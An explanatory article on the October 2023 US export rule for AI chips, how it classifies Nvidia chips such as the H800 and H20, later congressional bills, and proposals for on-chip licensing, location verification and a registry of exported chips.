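# The October 2023 US chip export rule and think tank proposals for governing AI computing power

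## The October 2023 rule and how it decides which chips need a license

In October 2023 the US Department of Commerce rewrote its limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to China. These chips do most of the calculation behind artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The department had first limited their sale a year earlier, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, responded with two new chips just outside the limits, the A800 and the H800. The 2023 rule covered both chips but left other gaps. Think tanks proposed closing these with enforcement features inside the chips, a government registry of who holds them, and identity checks on customers who rent computing power over the internet. The rule and these proposals are forms of compute governance, the attempt to influence who can build powerful AI, and how, by controlling the chips it needs.

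### Why governments turned to chips

An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers feed the model data and change these numbers a little at a time until its predictions improve. Almost all of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip can do many multiplications at once. A single chip would still need centuries to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Training therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates and on its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. After training, a chip that runs the model for users spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than calculation speed.

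Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. National security analysts saw this concentration as a way for the United States and its allies to slow China's military use of AI. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, thought governments might be able to use chips to enforce rules about dangerous training runs. Chips are physical, expensive and made by few firms, so they are easier to track than software and data, which are hard to count and can be copied almost for free.

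The two groups often worked in the same institutions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense-focused think tank in Washington, produced many of the proposals that shaped the debate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works mainly on risks from advanced AI, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies technology and security more broadly. RAND, a research organization that grew out of US Air Force planning, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large foreign policy think tank, also expanded their work on the subject.

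An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need one and announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses most applications, under a "presumption of approval" it grants most, and otherwise it weighs each case. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, BIS relies on its foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

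### The 2022 test and the A800 and H800

The first limits, which BIS issued on October 7, 2022, applied only to chips that passed both of two thresholds. The first was a speed score of 4,800. BIS calculated this score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the multiplication puts both on one scale. The second threshold was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second.

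Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. With that score and an interconnect that runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, it needed a license. For Chinese customers, Nvidia built the A800, which calculates just as fast but has an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the speed threshold. Its Chinese version, the H800, kept that speed for AI work, but Nvidia cut the interconnect from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Nvidia could legally sell both the A800 and the H800 to Chinese customers.

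A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded in its notice of the new rule that chips below the 2022 parameters could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A slower interconnect makes it harder to link thousands of chips, but engineers can partly compensate with better software and by dividing the work differently.

### The 2023 test

BIS dropped the interconnect threshold. CSET noted in an analysis of more than 100 chips that Nvidia had designed its products for China around this threshold. Classification now depends on a chip's total processing performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

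Total processing performance (TPP) is the 2022 speed score with a stricter definition. Exporters had complained that the 2022 score could be calculated in several ways. They now calculate it for every number format the chip supports and use the highest result. The calculation uses the chip's speed on dense matrices, because chip makers often advertise a speed twice as high that assumes many of the numbers are zero.

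Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. Only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors count, which in practice means dies made with manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometers or finer. An official explained in November 2023 that exporters must include the whole area of those dies, including caches, but leave out separate memory stacks. A company cannot get under the thresholds by splitting its design across several small chips on one circuit board, because the exporter must calculate both TPP and performance density for the whole board.

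Whether a chip meets the data center criterion depends on features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and on how the company advertises the chip. An exporter can use these measures to place any chip in one of four rows.

| Type of chip | Thresholds | Requirement for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Full license, presumption of denial |
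| Data center, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Not for data centers | TPP of 4,800 or more | Advance notice to BIS |
| All other chips | Below these lines | None under this rule |

BIS requires the advance notice under an exception it named Notified Advanced Computing. The seller must have a written purchase order and apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipment, which gives the government time to judge the risk. CSET describes the exception as an expedited license with an unknown standard of review.

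High-end gaming chips fall under the exception because they can calculate as fast as some data center chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, with roughly a tenth of the processing units switched off and a TPP of about 4,700.

BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer divided an H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of the speed and a quarter of the area. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy four times as many. But their density would be the same as the H100's, more than three times the 5.92 threshold, so each would still need a full license. BIS could have caught these chips by lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 for every chip. In CSET's reading, that would also have covered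 discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. The density measure separates older chips from new ones because older chips do less work per square millimeter.

### The sums for six Nvidia chips

The table applies both tests to Nvidia's published specifications. The speeds are for dense 8-bit operations.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | License for China, 2022 test | License for China, 2023 test |
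|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip fell outside both of the rule's tiers, so a seller needed no license under the rule and did not have to notify BIS. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is far below the upper tier's threshold of 4,800 and just below the 2,400 at which the first branch of the lower tier begins. Each tier also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is high enough, but the H20's density of 2.9 is below the minimums of 5.92 for the upper tier and 3.2 for the lower one.

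With a TPP of 2,368, Nvidia's H20 needs more than 740 square millimeters of logic to keep its performance density under 3.2. Nvidia therefore used the same large die as in the H100 but limited it to about 15 percent of the H100's speed. The 2023 test no longer counts interconnect speed, so the H20 has the full 900 gigabytes per second that Nvidia had cut from the H800. The test also has no threshold for memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. The H20 is a poor chip for training a large model, but its fast memory makes it a good one for running it.

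### Which countries and which companies

In 2022 the chip limits covered China and Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. BIS presumes it will deny licenses for exports to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It presumes it will approve licenses for exports to most buyers in the remaining countries on the list.

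The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the license requirement to sales anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a party to the deal, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China, a route that a rule based only on destination would have left open. According to CSET, BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention.

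In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse a license to ship H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese firm Alibaba, but would probably grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud. Shipping an H100 to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany also requires a license, and BIS would judge that application on its merits. The clause is weaker for chips that qualify for the notification exception, so a seller could send RTX 4090s to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without a license.

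The clause also covers only purchases. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same H100s from an American or European cloud provider. BIS asked for public comment on that problem and on possible safeguards in the hardware.

### The dispute over whether the limits work

BIS justified the rule on military grounds. It argued that advanced AI models could help design weapons of mass destruction, speed up battlefield decisions and guide hypersonic missiles, and that China intended to use such models to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. On this view, the rule succeeds if it delays Chinese developers in reaching dangerous capabilities by leaving them with fewer and worse chips, even if it doesn't stop Chinese AI development. CSET expected the rule to make Chinese firms rely on their stockpiles and on weaker chips, but called its effect on China's military modernization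 an open question.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, warned that broad controls by one country alone would encourage customers to look for foreign suppliers. It said American firms would then have less money for research, and China would have more reason to build its own chip industry. A member of Congress had passed on a similar complaint about the 2022 rule, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and had tried to keep its controls focused.

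The first later test of both positions came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or close to two months, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many commentators took this as proof that export controls had failed.

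DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023 and which calculates as fast as an H100 in AI training. Its engineers made up for much of the H800's slower interconnect by writing their own communication software and setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data. Their success is strong evidence against the 2022 test and supports BIS's decision to abandon it. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 thresholds, because the 2023 rule had already ended legal sales of the H800 in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The result does show that better methods can get more out of a limited stock of chips, but those methods also help American developers, who have more chips.

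The H20 makes the rule harder to defend. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year, worth about $12 billion. A million H20s have the TPP of roughly 150,000 H100s, so the rule had greatly reduced the training capacity China could buy for a given sum. But they have the memory bandwidth of almost 1.2 million H100s. Limiting arithmetic alone became less effective as companies put more of their computing into running models and into training methods in which the model generates large amounts of text.

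These sales also weaken the early claims about revenue. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $10.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the following year, which was the first full year under the 2023 rule. The losses came later, after the US government also restricted the H20.

The evidence on foreign substitutes is mixed. The 2023 rule made substitution harder because it also stopped Chinese designers from sending plans for equally powerful chips to TSMC without a license. BIS told foundries to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A companion rule limited China's access to manufacturing equipment, so Chinese firms have to rely mainly on domestic factories with less advanced tools.

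Yet when the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended that October. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still took in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, and freer sales probably would not have changed that, though industry can fairly say that the controls made Beijing more determined to achieve it.

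### From the H20 to the AI Overwatch Act

The second Trump administration inherited the argument over the H20 and has taken both sides. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and in December 2025 allowed sales of the H200, a far more powerful Nvidia chip.

In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. For Nvidia, this brought back in a new form the interconnect bandwidth measure that BIS had dropped in 2023. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China in exchange for licenses.

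BIS wrote the H200 decision into its regulations in January 2026. The 2023 thresholds stayed in place, so an H200 still needs a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, exceeds both limits. The exporter must show, among other things, that its sales to China will not leave American customers short. That requirement came from an idea in the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Senate passed the bill in 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Nvidia successfully lobbied to have it removed.

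In 2026, Senator Jim Banks backed another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would reduce the administration's discretion over chip exports. According to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill would prohibit exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity or give unauthorized parties remote access. It would also have to license each export individually. The version that Faisal described in December would give Congress 30 days to block such licenses and would also cover Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.

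The bill may become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted an article reporting that senators would add three measures to their version: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

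The last obstacle in the negotiations was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that shortly afterwards Scott opened a hearing at which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

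Outside observers thought that including the chip measures in the defense bill would help them pass. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

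Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills and could release the combined text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the January 2026 rule governs sales of the H200 until the president signs the legislation.

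## The CNAS proposal to build enforcement into the chips

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked the public to propose hardware features that would stop a restricted chip from working with large numbers of others to train a powerful AI model. BIS could then exempt chips with such a feature from the license requirement.

In an example BIS gave, a company would sell up to 256 AI chips as one product, with fast connections among them, but the product could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside it in at least one direction. The H100's interconnect is 900 times as fast as that limit. To train one model on several of these products, a developer would have to keep passing updates between them. For a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters, one full exchange would move 140 gigabytes and take more than two minutes over that link. A long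 training run can repeat the exchange hundreds of thousands of times.

A single set of 256 chips would still be useful. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on 2,048 chips, and the same run would take about 15 months on one set. BIS wanted to allow this kind of small or medium-scale training.

In BIS's sketch, each chip would use a cryptographic signature to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. A cryptographic signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. A tamperproof part of the chip would hold the key. BIS asked how long such products would take to develop, what they would cost and whether anyone would want them.

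### The argument of "Secure, Governable Chips"

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building on-chip mechanisms, security features that enforce or verify rules about a chip's use, into all export-controlled data center chips. They thought export controls worked badly on their own. To be effective, controls have to cover many products and countries, which costs American firms sales, gives foreign manufacturers a reason to drop American suppliers, and risks alienating partner countries. Broad controls are also hard to enforce, and smugglers were already getting around them.

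CNAS's follow-up paper for policymakers, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), added that the problem gets worse with time. As chips become faster and training methods more efficient, developers need less hardware each year to reach a given dangerous capability, so a government has to restrict more and more products to keep it out of reach. A mechanism in the chip could let the government target particular users or uses instead.

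This assumes that officials would relax the broad controls once the mechanisms existed, but the design does not require them to. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) claims more cautiously that such features could make controls less likely to spread to additional countries.

### The security module and remote attestation

The CNAS design centers on a security module, a small, hardened processor on every high-performance data center chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module also checks for an operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The firmware check also forces owners to install fixes for newly discovered security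 flaws.

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what a machine is running. The chip signs a statement about its hardware and software, and the person checking verifies the signature. CNAS would combine this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated region of the processor that protects the data inside it from being read or altered. An AI developer could then prove how much computation a training run had used without sharing the code or the training data.

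Versions of these features are already on sale. Apple uses one to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, Google checks remotely that chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and Intel sells processors with functions that customers can unlock later by license. Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment and verifies its own firmware. But companies mostly designed these products for owners who want the security to work, and export controls would require them to withstand owners who try to disable it.

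### One chip's license, renewed and refused

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of an operating license in enough detail to follow a single chip through the process.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has legally imported an H100 with Petrie's firmware. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number and perhaps states where the chip is and what it is for. The regulator approves the request and returns a small signed file containing that identification number, a license number and an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. At about 1.7 billion cycles per second, the allowance lasts roughly a week.

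The chip accepts the file only if the identification number matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance makes sense and the regulator's signature is genuine. It then records the license number so that nobody can use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter that runs down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license, and it resumes work if the owner has already loaded one.

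If an inspector visits and the chip is gone, the regulator stops issuing licenses for it. The chip works until the rest of its allowance is used up, then stops computing and returns an error message indicating that a license is required. Nobody has to find the chip or send it a command. To use it again, the new holder would have to apply to the regulator under false pretenses.

A short allowance disables a stolen chip sooner, but it also makes honest owners rely more on the regulator to respond on time. Petrie expected the burden to be tolerable because large companies own most AI chips and could automate the renewals. In this version, an owner who switches a chip off loses the rest of its current license.

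Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and thought a firmware update could add licensing to chips already in use. The changes seemed simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into its gaming chips in 2021. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because mining software had completely overcome the limit by May 2022.

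### How much security, and how soon

CNAS argued that the protection a chip needs depends on who holds it, and distinguished three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner would put little effort into defeating the mechanism. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner would cheat but try to avoid detection, and in an openly adversarial one, the owner would not care about being caught.

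CNAS proposed introducing the mechanisms in stages. Firmware updates could come first, with an early operating license tied to the terms of the export license. CNAS saw this as an extra precaution for exports that the government already planned to allow to places with a high risk of diversion, the resale of legally bought chips to buyers barred from having them. Next would come tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark. That can be enough to deter covert cheating if inspectors visit occasionally, because they could find the mark. Later generations would move toward tamper-proof hardware, which would reduce the need for inspections.

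CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. Counting from January 2024, the shorter estimate ended in mid-2025 and the longer one ends in January 2028. A later design, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), aimed for deployment by 2027. These dates apply only to new chips, because chips already in data centers can receive new firmware but not a new security module.

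### RAND's answer to the same question

RAND also responded to BIS's request with a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper concentrated on offline licensing, the scheme that Petrie later developed, and on the "fixed set," in which chips can communicate at high speed only within a limited group, much as in BIS's example.

CNAS's December paper describes two ways to build a fixed set. Each chip could carry an updatable list of approved partners. Two chips would exchange identification numbers before connecting, and each would slow or reject the connection if the other was not on its list. Alternatively, the chips could count the devices on their high-speed network and throttle themselves if the total exceeds a limit.

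RAND's two mechanisms, the license and the fixed set, correspond closely to what BIS had said might earn an exemption. CNAS wanted a general platform that could also enforce later rules, including international AI agreements not yet negotiated. A smuggled chip that requires a license is useless without one, while a smuggled chip from a fixed set can still run models for users. But a fixed set is easier for foreign customers to accept because it doesn't need weekly approval from a regulator.

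Researchers have also found ways to train models across distant sites with much less communication, so a bandwidth limit chosen in 2023 would be less effective today. CNAS anticipated this problem and recommended limits that the exporter could update after the sale.

### Paying chip firms with market access

Nvidia and its competitors would have to do most of the work but had little reason to. CNAS therefore recommended "advance export market commitments." The Commerce Department would publish a list of security features and promise better access to foreign markets to firms that built them. It might promise, for instance, to drop the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China or not to extend controls to more countries. The government would spend no money, and the reward for chip firms could be large because the controls had cost them so much revenue.

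Its other recommendations were mostly about organizing the work. The president would order the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to lead a working group on building the mechanisms into all controlled data center chips. NIST would also help fund outside research on parts such as tamper-proof enclosures. Officials would pay hackers to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security of existing chips, and would issue export licenses for riskier destinations only as the features were shown to work. American diplomats would bring in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which together hold most of the rest of the supply chain.

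By December 2024, CNAS had added a penalty to its proposed reward. In its example, BIS would presume approval for sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if a chip could verify its location, and presume denial if it could not. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, likewise proposed keeping the existing controls and adding new ones only for less secure chips.

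The Trump administration's decisions have undercut this bargain. CNAS had suggested using access to the Chinese market as a reward for building a security module, but when BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, Nvidia gained a route into that market without having to build one.

### What a delay can prove about location

Location verification is much simpler than the full CNAS design. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals can be forged and often cannot get through data center walls. Most proposals instead call for measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a "landmark," a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with its own key so that the server can identify the chip.

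Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, whose nearest coast is more than 1,500 kilometers away. This holds even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

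But the same circle includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so this measurement cannot show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The calculation gives only a maximum distance, and cables rarely run straight. If congestion lengthened the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the limit would grow to 3,000 kilometers and the measurement could no longer rule out China, even if the chip had never moved. Regulators would need landmarks close to the chips and would have to treat a slow response as a reason to investigate.

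IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, put the precision of these methods at between 10 and 1,000 kilometers. This is much less precise than satellite positioning but often good enough to tell whether a chip is in a forbidden country. The check does not show who is using the chip or for what. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that it also works only once the chip is running and online, so it would not detect a chip's disappearance between the port and the data center.

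Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Google tracks the location of AI chips across its own data centers for security, according to Reuters. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which are small sums for a company of Nvidia's size.

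### Objections to chips that enforce rules

An owner with physical access to a chip, plenty of time and a government's budget may be able to defeat its protections. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) concluded from this that the mechanisms would have to be nearly perfect. An adversary would put far more effort into breaking an export control than anyone puts into breaking into an iPhone, and a single shared flaw could expose every chip. Rohlf added that the scheme offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since buyers will choose chips without it.

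Avellar and Grunewald set a lower standard, under which a check is worth having if it makes evasion harder. Which standard applies depends on how the government uses the mechanism. If location checks help BIS choose which data centers to inspect, a few failures do little harm. But if BIS allows chips into China because an operating license will control them there, a flaw shared by all the chips could leave the whole shipment uncontrolled. CNAS's plan to move to harder settings only as the hardware improves is a sensible response to Rohlf, though it also means that the mechanisms will be weakest during the next few years. CNAS noted that the few allied countries in the supply chain could address the problem of chips without the feature by requiring it in all cutting-edge chips. That would work only until China could make comparable chips in large numbers.

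Foreign buyers may also fear a back door, a hidden way for others to get into the chip. One precedent is the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device from the US National Security Agency that gave officials a built-in way to read private data. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American proposals to track chips, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would only create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

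Supporters of location checks answer that the owner proves only a chip's rough position and nobody can watch what the chip is doing. CNAS also says it does not advocate letting anyone shut down chips remotely at will, and suggests that several parties, including companies and governments, might have to agree on each license. This is a good answer for location checks but less convincing for operating licenses, because a regulator that can refuse renewal can stop a foreign data center within a week. The data center's owner may not care much whether the chips stop because a license expired or because someone sent a shutdown command.

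Chip companies worry that such fears will drive away customers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed mandatory location checks, arguing that hasty legislation on "complex, costly, and unproven" features could damage global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The cost complaint is weak for location checks that run in software but stronger for tamper-proof hardware, which nobody has yet built for AI chips at scale and which could, as Rohlf notes, take up die space otherwise used for calculations.

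The effect on buyers' trust is harder to judge. China's reaction to the H20 shows that suspicion can affect sales even when a chip has no such mechanism. But location checks are mainly for buyers in places like Malaysia and the Gulf, who already face American license requirements. These buyers might accept a chip that reports its rough location if they could not otherwise buy one. Neither the industry association nor CNAS has produced evidence of what they would choose.

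### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Congress has taken up location verification, the least intrusive part of the idea. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Under Cotton's bill, the Commerce Department would require location verification within 180 days and then study whether to require further mechanisms, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to report signs of diversion or tampering.

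Under a version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August, a covered chip would, after a year, need a mechanism that permits location verification before anyone could export it, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. The text calls for "feasible and appropriate" technology without specifying a method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies could also rely on periodic on-site audits, for instance for data centers that stay offline. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

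The Act's location requirement doesn't include operating licenses or limits on clusters, so most of the objections to kill switches don't apply to it. The industry is also divided. GeoComply and other companies signed a letter supporting the bill, though GeoComply sells location checks to online businesses and so has an interest in the outcome.

Nvidia has already built much of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced optional software for data center operators that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer the software on its Blackwell chips first. A year later Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

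This makes it hard to argue that location checks are technically unproven, but the operators who install voluntary software will mostly be those with nothing to hide. A legal requirement would reach more of the rest. Even then, a location check is far more useful if officials know where each chip should be, and BIS has no central record of that.

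## Estimates of chip smuggling and the proposal for a registry with spot checks

In October 2023, a week after BIS announced the new chip rule, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that the agency keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a small random sample of them. Their CNAS working paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), drew on a longer IAPS study, Grunewald and Aird's *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023).

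There was little sign of large-scale smuggling at the time. Reporters had found sellers in Shenzhen offering small numbers of controlled chips, and a video on a Chinese website showed someone with four H100s. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds, or plausibly a few thousand, controlled chips would reach China in 2023, compared with the tens of thousands a leading AI developer then had.

They expected smuggling to grow. The rules set a fixed performance threshold while chips kept improving, so the gap between what Chinese companies could buy legally and what everyone else could buy would widen each year. Far more controlled chips would also be in circulation, creating more chances to divert some.

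### The 2023 forecast

The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how far smuggling could grow. They gave each unknown quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, a range of plausible values. A computer then picked a value from each range at random, calculated the number of smuggled chips, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

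Grunewald and Aird simulated two scenarios for 2025. If many shell companies each bought a few chips from distributors, they would get about 1,500 into China, with a 95 percent range of 10 to 190,000. If a few real cloud companies acted as fronts and bought in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, the estimate was 14,000, with a range of 900 to 210,000. Bulk buyers face stricter vetting but get many more chips from each seller.

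Grunewald and Aird estimated 5,500 chips, with a range of 150 to 200,000, after allowing for their doubts about both scenarios. The CNAS paper put smuggling capacity at thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. These figures are based on the assumption that smugglers would make a concerted effort and governments would take no new countermeasures.

### How the registry would work

Under the CNAS proposal, exporters would report each chip's buyer as a condition of a license with a presumption of approval from BIS. Owners would then have to report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost.

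Every two weeks, BIS would draw chips from the registry at random and tell their owners to mail them to one of about 30 American commercial offices around the world. Staff would scan each chip to identify it, look for tampering, check where the package came from and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

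Removing working chips from data centers for inspection would add little to the replacements operators already make when chips fail. CNAS estimated that about 100 of every 2,000 chips fail each year, and the inspections would require one more swap.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose there are one million exported chips (S) and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them (N), enough for a large training cluster. A random check then has a 1 percent chance of landing on a diverted chip and a 99 percent chance of missing. The chance that every one of *n* checks misses is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 90 percent chance (p) of at least one hit, that number has to fall to 0.1:

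n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S) = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229

Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounded up to one for every 2,000 chips. With ten million exported chips and the same 10,000 missing, BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year.

The 90 percent figure is the chance that BIS would find at least one missing chip in 229 checks if 10,000 chips were missing. It is not the chance that nobody is smuggling if all 229 checks come back clean.

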